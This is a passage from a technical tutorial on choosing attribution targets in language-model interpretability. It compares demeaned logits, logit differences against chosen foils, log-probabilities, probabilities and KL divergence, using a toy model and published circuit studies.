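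A smaller set needs a justification, though. A researcher who averages only over cities has decided not to explain why the model predicts a city at all, and the ranking will contain nothing about that. The set may also be hard to define, because city names often take several tokens. A list of capitals might therefore be a list of their first tokens, some of which also begin ordinary words. Averaging over the model's 100 most likely tokens avoids compiling a list by hand, but the baseline then changes from prompt to prompt, and so does the meaning of a score.

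To use a subset average instead of the full vocabulary average, the researcher averages the unembedding vectors of the chosen tokens and subtracts the result from u_w. The tools by Hanna and colleagues accept custom directions as targets and include a notebook demonstrating this, so the rest of the graph computation stays the same.

### As a default for exploration

Early in an investigation, a researcher often doesn't know which other tokens, if any, were serious candidates. The vocabulary average is a sensible default then because it doesn't require choosing a rival token or a list of tokens. It is also the same for every prompt, so researchers can compare a feature's scores across many prompts in one model if they account for differences in the final normalization.

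The vocabulary average is also robust to the unrelated tokens that many features raise by accident. If a "say 15" feature also adds 2 to the logit for "duty", then in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens this lowers the feature's score for "15" by only 0.00004. With a baseline of ten tokens that included "duty", it would lower the score by 0.2. Averaging over many tokens also tends to cancel accidental effects in opposite directions, leaving mostly the shared shift that the researcher wants to remove.

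Subtracting the vocabulary average is a weaker default when comparing models with different vocabularies. A model whose vocabulary contains more foreign-language fragments or rarely used tokens may have a lower average for reasons unrelated to the prompt. A demeaned logit of 12 in one model and 9 in another therefore doesn't show that the first predicts its answer more strongly. It is better to compare the answers' probabilities, provided the answer is a single token in both models.

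## Attributing to the difference between two tokens' logits

A logit difference compares the target token with one alternative that the researcher chooses, called the foil, whereas a demeaned logit compares it mostly with tokens the model was unlikely to produce. Features that raise the target's and the foil's logits equally get a score of zero, and the ranking of the other features depends heavily on the foil.

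### The log-odds between two tokens

For a target token w and a foil f, the softmax denominators are the same, so they cancel:

log(p(w) / p(f)) = logit(w) − logit(f)

The logit difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. In the toy model, the logit for Paris is 1 higher than the logit for London, so Paris is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. It is 4 higher than the logit for "the", so Paris is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as "the".

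The vector t is u_w − u_f, so anything that all the unembedding vectors have in common cancels, and centring the model makes no difference. The scores add up to the target once the constants are included. One of these constants is GPT-2 small's bias towards John over Mary, which doesn't cancel. In a model that caps its logits, the log-odds are the difference between the capped logits. In the toy model with a cap of 8, this difference is about 0.55 instead of 1.

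Each row below uses a different foil for the same prediction.

| Target | A | B ("say a capital") | C ("France") | D ("Britain") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris − London | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris − Rome | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris − "the" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Feature B is absent from the explanation when the foil is a capital and ties for first place when the foil is "the". Feature D matters only when the foil is London.

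The difference between two tokens' logits doesn't depend on the logits of other tokens. If a new feature raised Rome's logit from 5 to 10, the logit difference between Paris and London would still be 1, but the probability of Paris would fall from 0.657 to about 0.05. It therefore helps to report the two tokens' combined probability. In the toy model, Paris and London together have 90 per cent, so comparing them covers most of the probability.

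### Contrastive explanations of the prompt

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this kind of question to language models. They scored the words of the prompt instead of internal features, but used the same target. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". Standard attribution methods usually give the highest score to the last word of the prompt, "from", which helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". The important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

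They adapted three existing methods. If q(w) is the model's output for token w and x_i is the embedding of the i-th word of the prompt, the contrastive scores are:

- Gradient norm: the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of ∇(q(w) − q(f)), where the gradient is with respect to x_i.
- Gradient × input: ∇(q(w) − q(f)) · x_i.
- Erasure: the fall in q(w) on zeroing out x_i, minus the fall in q(f).

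For the last two, one can compute ordinary scores for each token and subtract them. This doesn't work for the gradient norm, because two large gradients can point in nearly the same direction, and their difference is then small even though both norms are large. The gradient norm also has no sign, so it can't show whether a word favoured the target or the foil.

Yin and Neubig tested the scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They wrote rules to find the earlier word that determines which sentence is correct, here "Katherine", and checked how highly each method ranked it. Contrastive scores did better overall than ordinary ones on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage of contrastive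 scores tended to be larger when the determining word was further from the prediction.

The test slightly favours the contrastive methods, because its rules look for the word that decides between "herself" and "himself", and only the contrastive scores measure influence on that choice. An ordinary score that ranks "help" highly may correctly explain why a pronoun comes next. So the result shows that a logit difference isolates a chosen distinction well, but not that ordinary scores are wrong about the prediction as a whole.

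Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with gradient × input, and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. They were right 63.1 per cent of the time with erasure and 64.6 per cent with contrastive erasure. The gains from adding a foil are small. On the half of the examples where the model had chosen the wrong word, the students were right only about 52 per cent of the time even with the best explanations, which is close to guessing.

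The later paper *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which computes contrastive scores by splitting the logit itself. The method treats the attention weights as fixed and splits each attention layer's update to a logit among the token positions it reads from. It then traces each position back to the prompt, because by the later layers a position holds a mixture of several words. If one position adds 10 to a logit and is half made up of the word "upon", and another adds 4 and is a quarter "upon", that word gets 5 + 1 = 6. The word's contrastive score is its score for the target minus its score for the foil.

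When GPT-2 small must choose between "has" and "have" in one example sentence, ALTI-Logit attributes the choice to "report", the noun the verb must agree with. The gradient and erasure methods don't identify "report", and their results differ from one another. Across several sets of grammar tests, splitting the logit matched the known evidence better than those methods did. Tracing positions back to the prompt helped most when the evidence was far from the prediction. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) extends ALTI-Logit to Llama models.

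### The indirect object identification study

Most of the later habits around logit differences come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small. The researchers looked for every attention head that helps the model with prompts like those in the TransformerLens notebook, in which John and Mary go somewhere together and John then gives something to someone. The answer is Mary, the indirect object. They generated the prompts by filling 15 templates with random places, objects and single-token names.

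Their target was the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, the name that appears twice. They say little about why the subject should be the foil, but the algorithm they propose for the task suggests a reason. It finds the names in the sentence, removes any that appear more than once and outputs the one left over. John is the answer a model would give if it found the names but failed to remove the repeated one. Evidence that a name comes next supports John and Mary about equally and mostly cancels, so the difference isolates the removal step, which they wanted to study.

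Over 100,000 prompts, the average logit difference was 3.56, and the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3 per cent of them. But the average probability of the correct name was only 49 per cent. On a prompt with exactly these average values, the repeated name would have a probability of about 1.4 per cent (49 divided by e^3.56), which leaves nearly half the total for tokens that are neither name. The correct name can therefore have a higher logit than the repeated name without being the top prediction. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 per cent of such prompts right, although some of the difference from 99.3 per cent may come from different prompts.

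#### Heads for and against the answer

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a prompt and replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect the logits only along paths that skip the other attention heads, and measured how the average logit difference changed.

Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. The first number is the layer, counting from zero, and the second is the head. These heads attend mostly to the indirect object and copy whichever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the difference, because these heads attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid large losses when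 it is wrong.

The choice of target affected which heads the researchers could see. When they disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They identified eight of these backup heads and examined what each did before the name movers were disabled. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. Such a head raises the logits of both Mary and John, so its contributions roughly cancel in the difference, and a ranking by logit difference would put it near the bottom.

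Fixed attention patterns would hide another part of the mechanism. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 help produce the answer mainly by stopping the name movers from attending to "John". An attribution graph would trace the answer back to "Mary" but show little of these four heads' effect on where the name movers attend, even with a different foil.

#### The 87 per cent figure

The full circuit had 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names, and measured the logit difference again. The difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the original difference.

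That number became a standard way of scoring circuits, and it is less solid than it looks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that Wang and colleagues averaged the differences over all prompts first and then divided:

recovery = average(circuit's difference) / average(full model's difference)

One could instead divide on each prompt and then average:

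recovery = average(circuit's difference / full model's difference)

The second formula gives substantially higher percentages for the same circuit. For example, if the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the first formula gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. The second gives the average of 75 and 200 per cent, which is 137.5 per cent. When the full model only slightly favours the right answer on a prompt, the denominator is tiny, so that prompt's ratio can dominate the average. Miller and colleagues found recoveries of tens of thousands of per cent on single prompts.

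The ratio of averages is the safer of the two, but overshooting on some prompts makes up for falling short on others. In the test by Miller and colleagues, scores for individual prompts varied widely, so they concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single examples. They recommend looking at the worst case as well as the average. Plotting the circuit's logit difference against the model's, with one point per prompt, would show both without dividing.

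A circuit can also recover nearly 100 per cent of the logit difference while missing parts. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit that left out both the backup heads and the two heads that work against the answer. Its average difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit came, because the effects of the omitted heads largely cancelled out. The simpler circuit did worse when they disabled the same additional heads in it and in the full model and compared the results.

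The same weakness appears when the prompts change. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appear twice, and the model's average logit difference dropped to 1.23. On comparable prompts, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuit recovers far more than 100 per cent of the model's difference, because the model's difference shrank while the circuit's stayed high. The circuit did the task better than the model, so it was not a faithful copy. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that a circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the model's, so a search that only maximises it can end up with a circuit that outperforms the model.

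### The benchmark's metric

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), was an attempt to standardise such scores. It pairs every prompt with a counterfactual prompt, an altered version of the original, and uses the answer to the counterfactual as the foil. The attribution then explains why the model gave the answer to the original prompt rather than the answer to the altered one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the same foil but also subtracts the logit difference on the altered prompt from the logit difference on the original, which shows how much that difference changes with the prompt.

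In the benchmark, the score for a circuit C is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than nothing at all, and 1 means that it has the same logit difference as the full model. If the full model's difference is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the empty circuit's is 1, faithfulness is 2/3, whereas the calculation behind the 87 per cent figure would give 3/4. The two numbers aren't comparable, even for the same circuit and the same foil.

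Mueller and colleagues took this formula from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which builds circuits from interpretable features instead of whole heads. The log-odds metric used for those circuits, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities, equals the logit difference. Feature circuits are just as prone to overshooting. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences whose openings are easy to misread, uses the logit difference between a continuation that fits the misreading and one that doesn't. Its feature circuit had a faithfulness of 3.48 for one kind of sentence and only 0.20 for another.

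Whether a faithfulness above 1 is good depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute two scores from a curve of faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. The first is the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which increases with any departure from the full model, so smaller is better. In the toy model with London as the foil, a circuit containing only C has a logit difference of 2, against 1 for the full model, so its faithfulness is 2. That value improves the first score but worsens the second, because the circuit leaves out D, which is part of how the model arrives at its answer.

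The second score suits explaining a prediction rather than finding the parts that make a model good at a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark.

Mueller and colleagues write in a footnote that "the metric defines the task", and they make the same point about the counterfactual. If the altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes preferring the indirect object to a random name instead of naming the indirect object. The altered prompt must also have a different answer from the original, because otherwise the target and the foil are the same token and the difference is always zero.

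### Finding foils for a model's mistakes

The foil is easy to choose when a researcher has designed the prompts. When a model makes an error in ordinary use, it isn't obvious which token it should have produced, or even where in the text it went wrong.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, developed a partly automated procedure for this. Their target is the mistaken token and the foil is a correct alternative, so positive scores mark what pushed the model towards its mistake. They apply it to failures of small open models on four benchmarks:

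1. Four other language models each read the output and point to the first token that sends it wrong. If at least two agree, a person checks their choice.
2. The researchers go through the failing model's ten most likely tokens at that position and pick the highest-ranked one that would put the answer back on track.
3. If none of the ten would, they look at the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and failing that, choose a token by hand.
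4. They keep the pair only if the mistaken token leads by more than 1, which means odds of at least 2.7 to 1.

Step 4 uses a threshold partly because running a model at lower numerical precision can shift a logit difference by up to 0.5. The threshold also protects against near ties between two tokens, where large positive and negative scores can sum to almost zero and any feature's share of the total becomes meaningless.

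One of the failures came from a request for an itinerary without commas. A 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The foil was "and". The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, but it did in a 4-billion-parameter model.

Requiring that the foil correct the answer is sensible, but it excludes many failures. Tan and colleagues found usable pairs for 17 to 41 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and the most common reason for dropping a case was that no foil qualified. Their findings therefore apply to mistakes that one different token could have fixed, and mostly leave out mistakes that build up over many steps.

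They also tested how much the choice of foil matters. For 12 randomly chosen failures, they repeated the attribution with three more foils each. On average, 7.51 of the ten prompt tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. They conclude that the qualitative conclusions are stable. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, all the foils were plausible alternatives to the same mistake, and about a quarter of the top ten still changed. The toy model shows that more can change when one of the foils is a different kind of word. Tan and colleagues also did not test internal features, which may be more sensitive to the foil than words in a prompt are.

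### Choosing a foil

The model's second most likely token is the easiest foil to defend, because it is the token the model came closest to predicting instead. A program can pick it without any knowledge of the task. But the runner-up can be almost the same answer as the target. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contained a lower-case "paris", and feature C raised its logit by 1.8. With that token as the foil, C's score would drop from 2 to 0.2, even though C is the reason the model answered Paris. The remaining attribution would mostly explain the capital letter. Reading the top few tokens and skipping spelling variants helps avoid this problem.

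The runner-up also changes from prompt to prompt. If it is a name on one prompt and "the" on the next, features for "a name comes next" will score near zero on the first and highly on the second. Averaging those scores over a hundred prompts mixes different comparisons, so the result has no clear interpretation.

For a set of prompts, a better foil is the answer to a minimally different prompt, as with "has" and "have", the two names, or the benchmark's counterfactuals, because attribution then explains the same contrast for every prompt. But subtracting the logits cancels whatever contributes equally to both. A circuit found with the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" therefore shows almost nothing about why the model predicts a name at all, and is not a full explanation of why it predicts "Mary". The foil may also be a token that the model was unlikely to choose, so its probability should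 be reported.

Answers longer than one token are also a problem. *Beyond Patching* follows the common practice of using only the first token of names, such as country names. The logit difference between "United States" and "United Kingdom" would then be zero, because both begin with "United".

An implausible foil has the opposite fault. Subtracting the logit of "the" gives B the same score as C. In a real model, subtracting the logit of a closing bracket used in computer code would raise the scores of features for English prose, nouns and capital letters, most of which would score just as well if the target were London. The result resembles attribution to the demeaned logit, since most of the vocabulary is implausible too, but a single foil lacks the benefit of averaging. If the "say 15" feature happens to add 2 to the logit of "duty", subtracting the vocabulary average lowers its score by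 almost nothing, but using "duty" as the foil lowers it by the full 2.

#### Which token moved

A logit difference can change while the target token's logit stays the same. Feature D scores −1 for Paris minus London. Deleting D raises the difference from 1 to 2 by lowering London's logit from 6 to 5, while Paris's logit stays at 7. A researcher who reported that D "suppresses Paris" would be right that D lowers the odds of Paris relative to London, but D does so by raising London's logit.

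Computing the scores for the two tokens separately resolves this. Raw logits are a poor choice here because they reintroduce shifts shared by all tokens. Demeaned logits work, and subtracting one token's logit from the other's cancels the average.

| Feature | Demeaned score for Paris | Demeaned score for London | Paris − London |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B ("say a capital") | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
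| C ("France") | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| D ("Britain") | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1 |

A and B both score zero for the difference, but for different reasons, and only the separate scores show that B has an effect. D mainly affects London. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the pattern would be clearer because C's score for London and D's score for Paris would both be close to zero.

The same check applies to interventions. If deleting a feature shrinks the gap between the logits for Mary and John, the feature may have raised Mary's logit or lowered John's, and these are different mechanisms. Wang and colleagues distinguished them by measuring separately how much the name movers wrote towards each name.

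#### Several foils at once

When there is enough compute, it is best to calculate the scores against several foils and show them side by side, as in the first table of this section. Feature C scores 2 against every foil, so it is specific to Paris. Feature B has a nonzero score only against the foil that isn't a capital, so it supports capitals in general. Feature D has a nonzero score against only one foil, so it is about that foil. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the rows.

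The foils should differ in kind, because ten European capitals would give ten nearly identical rows. Yin and Neubig computed explanations for common words against 10,000 foils and grouped the foils whose explanations were alike, which suggests a way to check for such repetition. One group for the target "he" consisted of female pronouns, and one for "man" consisted of inanimate nouns such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". Choosing one foil from each group would cover more distinctions than using the model's top ten tokens, which often belong to the same group.

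For a prediction like "Paris", three foils may be enough: the other city with the highest logit, a plausible word that isn't a city, and the answer to a slightly altered prompt. Researchers should fix the rule for choosing foils before they see the attribution scores, because in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens they could easily find a foil that makes a feature they favour rank first.

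## Attributing to log-probabilities and other softmax outputs

A logit difference covers only two tokens, and the researcher has to choose one of them as the foil. A log-probability needs no foil because it covers the whole vocabulary, with softmax weighting every rival token by its own probability. Training also increases it, since the usual loss is the negative log-probability of the token that came next. But softmax is nonlinear, so the vector t now depends on the model's output and the scores don't add up to the log-probability.

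### The gradient of a log-probability

The log-probability of token w is

log p(w) = logit(w) − log Σ_v exp(logit(v))

Differentiating the last term with respect to the logit of v gives exp(logit(v)) divided by the sum, which is p(v). With the final normalization frozen, the gradient of each logit is its unembedding vector, so

t = u_w − Σ_v p(v) u_v

This is the target token's unembedding vector minus a weighted average of all of them. The demeaned logit has the same form with equal weights. Since the probabilities sum to one, the vector also equals

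t = Σ_v p(v) (u_w − u_v)

and u_w − u_v is the target vector for a logit difference with v as the foil. A feature's log-probability score is therefore the average of its logit-difference scores against every possible foil, weighted by how likely the model was to produce each one. The table shows this for the toy model, with each foil's probability in brackets.

| Feature | Paris − London (0.242) | Paris − Rome (0.089) | Paris − "the" (0.012) | Log-probability score |
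|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B ("say a capital") | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
| C ("France") | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| D ("Britain") | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.47 |

The total of 0.47 can't be the log-probability of Paris, which is −0.42, because log-probabilities are never positive. The scores sum to logit(w) − Σ_v p(v) logit(v), which works out as

log p(w) + H, where H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

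H is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. In the toy model it is 0.89, and adding it to the log-probability gives −0.42 + 0.89 = 0.47. The completeness test therefore still works if the researcher includes the constants and compares the sum with the log-probability plus the entropy.

### Counting probability instead of tokens

Suppose a feature adds h to the logit of every token in a set S with total probability P(S). The feature's score is h × (1 − P(S)) if S includes the target and −h × P(S) otherwise.

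With the demeaned logit, scores depend on how many tokens are in S, so in a large vocabulary B keeps almost all of its raw score and D scores almost nothing. Suppose a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains 200 capitals, which together hold 98.8 per cent of the probability, as the three capitals do in the toy model. With the log-probability, B would keep only 1.2 per cent of its raw score, and D would score −0.24 if London's probability stayed the same. The log-probability therefore separates the France feature from the general capitals feature (B) and gives the Britain feature (D) a clearly negative score.

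It does this by giving B a score near zero. A researcher who wants to know why the model named a capital at all will learn little from the log-probability scores, because the model's likely alternatives were also capitals. Even though the researcher hasn't chosen a foil, the model's output probabilities determine one, which in this case is mostly London.

Averaging over all the competing tokens reduces the problem of a runner-up that is almost the same answer. C scored only 0.2 with the lower-case "paris" as the foil. If A and B raise "paris" as much as they raise any capital, C's log-probability score is 0.52, because the average still includes London and Rome.

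### Saturation

The target contributes nothing to the weighted average, because u_w − u_w is zero. Leaving it out and rescaling the other weights gives

t = (1 − p(w)) × Σ_{v≠w} r_v (u_w − u_v), where r_v = p(v) / (1 − p(w))

The sum is the contrast between the target and its competitors, and r_v is competitor v's share of the probability not assigned to the target. When the target is "Paris", the shares are 0.705 for "London", 0.260 for "Rome" and 0.035 for "the", and the factor in front of the sum is 0.343.

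That factor shrinks every score as p(w) approaches 1. For example, raising C's contribution to Paris's logit from 2 to 6.2 takes the probability of Paris to 0.992 and the factor to 0.008. C's log-probability score then falls from 0.69 to 0.05, even though deleting C would cut the probability of Paris to 0.206. The same factor shrinks the scores of B and D to 0.0005 and −0.005.

Within one prompt, every score is multiplied by the same factor, so the order of the features and their shares of the total stay the same. Pruning an attribution graph with a single target doesn't change either, because it depends only on those shares.

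When log-probability attributions are averaged over prompts, the resulting list of important features mostly reflects the prompts on which the model was unsure. Suppose that on one prompt the model gives the right token a probability of 0.992, and feature X adds 5 to that token's logit and nothing to any other. On a second prompt the probability is 0.5, and feature Y adds 1. The log-probability scores are 5 × 0.008 = 0.04 for X and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for Y. Y's average score over the two prompts is about 12 times X's, although X adds five times as much to the logit.

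Whether this is a distortion depends on the question. If a researcher wants to know which features would change the model's loss when altered slightly, prompts on which the model is already certain should get little weight. But those prompts are often the clearest examples for a researcher studying what produces the right answers, and they contribute almost nothing to the average.

The remedy is to drop the factor and use the contrast alone. This is the gradient of the log-odds of the target against everything else:

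log(p(w) / (1 − p(w))) = logit(w) − log Σ_{v≠w} exp(logit(v))

The logit difference is the target's log-odds against one other token, and this quantity is its log-odds against all the others together. In the toy model the scores are 0 for A, 0.07 for B, 2 for C and −0.71 for D. The score is exact for a feature like C, which changes only the target's logit. Deleting C lowers the log-odds by exactly 2, from 0.65 to −1.35. Computing the right-hand side directly is safer than dividing log-probability scores by 1 − p(w), which may round to zero when p(w) is close to 1.

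### How far the scores are from the effect of deletion

In the toy model, a feature's score for a raw logit or logit difference equals the change in that output when the feature is deleted. This doesn't hold for softmax outputs, because the gradient is accurate only for small changes and deleting a feature can cause a large one.

| Feature | Log-probability score | Fall in log-probability on deletion | Probability score | Fall in probability on deletion |
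|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B ("say a capital") | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| C ("France") | 0.69 | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D ("Britain") | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.12 |

The log-probability scores for B and C are too small, and the score for D exaggerates its harm. All three errors are in the same direction because log-probability is a concave function of the logits. Its curve bends downwards, so a straight-line estimate puts the log-probability after a deletion too high. The true fall is therefore never smaller than the score, as long as the deletion changes the logits by the amounts that attribution assigns to the feature.

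The error can be severe for features that promote a whole class of tokens. Suppose B added 8 to the logit of each capital instead of 2, and "the" still had a probability of 0.012. B's score would be 8 × 0.012, or about 0.1, but deleting B would shift almost all the probability to "the" and lower the log-probability of Paris by 3.6. The score would be this far off even with Paris at only 66 per cent. The log-odds do little better, with a score of 0.28 against a true fall of 4.7. A logit difference with "the" as the foil would give B its full score of 8.

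### Probability as the target

Since the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, the target vector for a probability is the log-probability's vector multiplied by p(w). The factor in front of the contrast becomes p(w) × (1 − p(w)), which has a maximum of 0.25 at p(w) = 0.5. It shrinks towards zero as p(w) approaches 0 or 1, so a probability target saturates when the model gives the token almost no chance as well as when it is almost certain of it.

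Within one prompt, the factor again cancels, so probability and log-probability rank the features identically. In the table, C's probability score happens to match its true effect because the probability curve is S-shaped, and overshooting on one part of the curve offsets undershooting on another. B's score, however, is about a third of its true effect.

The choice matters more when researchers intervene on the model. The main method is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how the results depend on the metric in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

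One of their tasks was recalling facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They tested GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on 145 pairs of prompts. They disrupted the subject of the prompt either by swapping it for a similar one (the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower) or by adding random noise to its embeddings. Then they restored the original MLP outputs at each token position, five adjacent layers at a time. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues had suggested that models look up such facts at the last token of the subject. To measure how strongly the effects were concentrated there, Zhang and Nanda divided the summed effects at the last subject token by those at the middle subject tokens.

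| How they disrupted the subject | Ratio, probability | Ratio, logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping in a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the metric is probability, the last subject token has the largest effect. With the logit difference, the two groups of positions have nearly equal effects, and under noise the middle tokens matter more. The same pattern appeared with other window sizes and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a claim about location can depend heavily on the metric. It doesn't establish which result is right, because nobody knows independently where GPT-2 XL stores these facts.

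The shape of softmax probably explains part of the gap. Suppose the disrupted model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01. Restoring one activation raises the answer's logit by 2 and restoring another raises it by 4, with the other logits unchanged. The probability rises by 0.06 in the first case and by 0.35 in the second. An effect twice as large in logits is almost six times as large in probability, so plots of probability have sharper peaks.

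#### Components that lower the right answer

Zhang and Nanda also tried to rediscover heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of the correct name in the John-and-Mary task. They swapped the repeated name for the other one, restored each head's original output in turn, and flagged any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They found both heads when they measured the effect by logit difference, but only 10.7 when they measured it by probability.

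In the disrupted run, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03. Probability can't fall below zero, so restoring a head that works against that answer can't have an average effect worse than −0.03. The average effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the cut-off, two standard deviations below the average, at −0.027. A head would have to remove nearly all the remaining probability to be flagged, and head 11.10 missed the cut-off with an effect of −0.022.

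Zhang and Nanda then used a stronger disruption, replacing all the names with unrelated ones, which lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Probability now detected neither head, while the logit difference still detected both. With noise, which left the answer an average probability of 0.13, probability detected both heads. For this reason, they recommend avoiding probability as a metric. But when they swapped the repeated name, both metrics detected only one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output.

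Their comparison didn't include log-probability, but probability's floor at zero wouldn't affect it, because halving a probability lowers its logarithm by 0.69 whether it starts at 0.03 or 0.0005. Log-probability has a ceiling at zero, however. When the model gives an answer a probability of 99.2 per cent, removing a component that works against the answer can raise the answer's log-probability by at most 0.008. A researcher looking for such components can therefore use log-probability when starting from a disrupted run, but should use a logit difference or the log-odds when starting from an undisturbed run where the answer already has a high probability.

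### What practitioners recommend

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare the metrics from their own experience. They trust logit difference most, mainly because it is close to linear. A component can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount, but the resulting change in probability depends on everything else. They point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting point.

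They also plot several metrics for one experiment on GPT-2 medium, with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The log-probability of the answer levels off after about layer 17, once the answer has become the model's top choice. The probability jumps at around the same layer, although the logit difference rises only modestly there. The rank of the answer jumps at layer 15 and shows no other change. A reader who saw only the probability might conclude that something decisive happens at layer 17, while one who saw only the rank would pick layer 15.

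Heimersheim and Nanda consider log-probability a good metric but list three flaws. It can saturate, and it can't separate a component that raises both John and Mary from one that raises only Mary. It can also rise either because the model promoted the answer or because it suppressed the rivals. Scoring the target and its rivals separately shows which of these happened, as it does for a logit difference.

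A clear advantage of log-probability over logit difference is that damage to the model doesn't look like success. Suppose a disrupted model gives the correct answer, Paris, 1.7 per cent and London 95 per cent, a logit difference of −4. A patch that breaks the model and makes all 50,000 tokens equally likely raises the difference to 0. If the undisturbed model had a difference of 4, the patch would seem to have restored half of what was lost. But the log-probability of Paris would fall from −4.1 to −10.8.

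For that reason, and because computing a metric takes almost no compute once the model has run, Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating many metrics and comparing them. At least one should be continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

### KL divergence from the unmodified output

A log-probability still singles out one token. Researchers who want to explain the model's whole output often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output of the unmodified model, p, and the output after some change, p′:

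KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / p′(v))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It needs no target token or foil. In the toy model, the KL divergence is 0 after deleting A, 0.050 after deleting B, 0.474 after deleting C and 0.076 after deleting D.

These numbers are also the errors in the log-probability scores. If deleting a feature takes δ_v from each token's logit, and Z and Z′ are the softmax denominators before and after, then

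- the fall in log p(w) is δ_w + log Z′ − log Z
- the log-probability score of the feature is δ_w − Σ_v p(v) δ_v
- the KL divergence is Σ_v p(v) δ_v + log Z′ − log Z

The first line, the true fall in log-probability, is the sum of the score and the KL divergence below it. For C, 0.686 + 0.474 = 1.160, and for D, −0.242 + 0.076 = −0.166. A KL divergence is never negative, so the true fall is never smaller than the score. The score is therefore a good estimate only for features whose deletion barely changes the output as a whole.

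KL divergence takes every token in the output distribution into account, which is also a drawback. In the John-and-Mary task, about half the weight in the sum falls on tokens other than the correct name, so features that matter only to those tokens will contribute to the result. KL divergence also doesn't show the direction of an effect. D makes Paris less likely and C makes it more likely, but both have positive values.

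#### Why its gradient is zero

The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the logit of v is p′(v) − p(v). On the unmodified run, p′ equals p and the divergence is at its minimum, so the derivative is zero for every token and every feature gets an attribution score of zero. In the toy model, A and C would both score zero.

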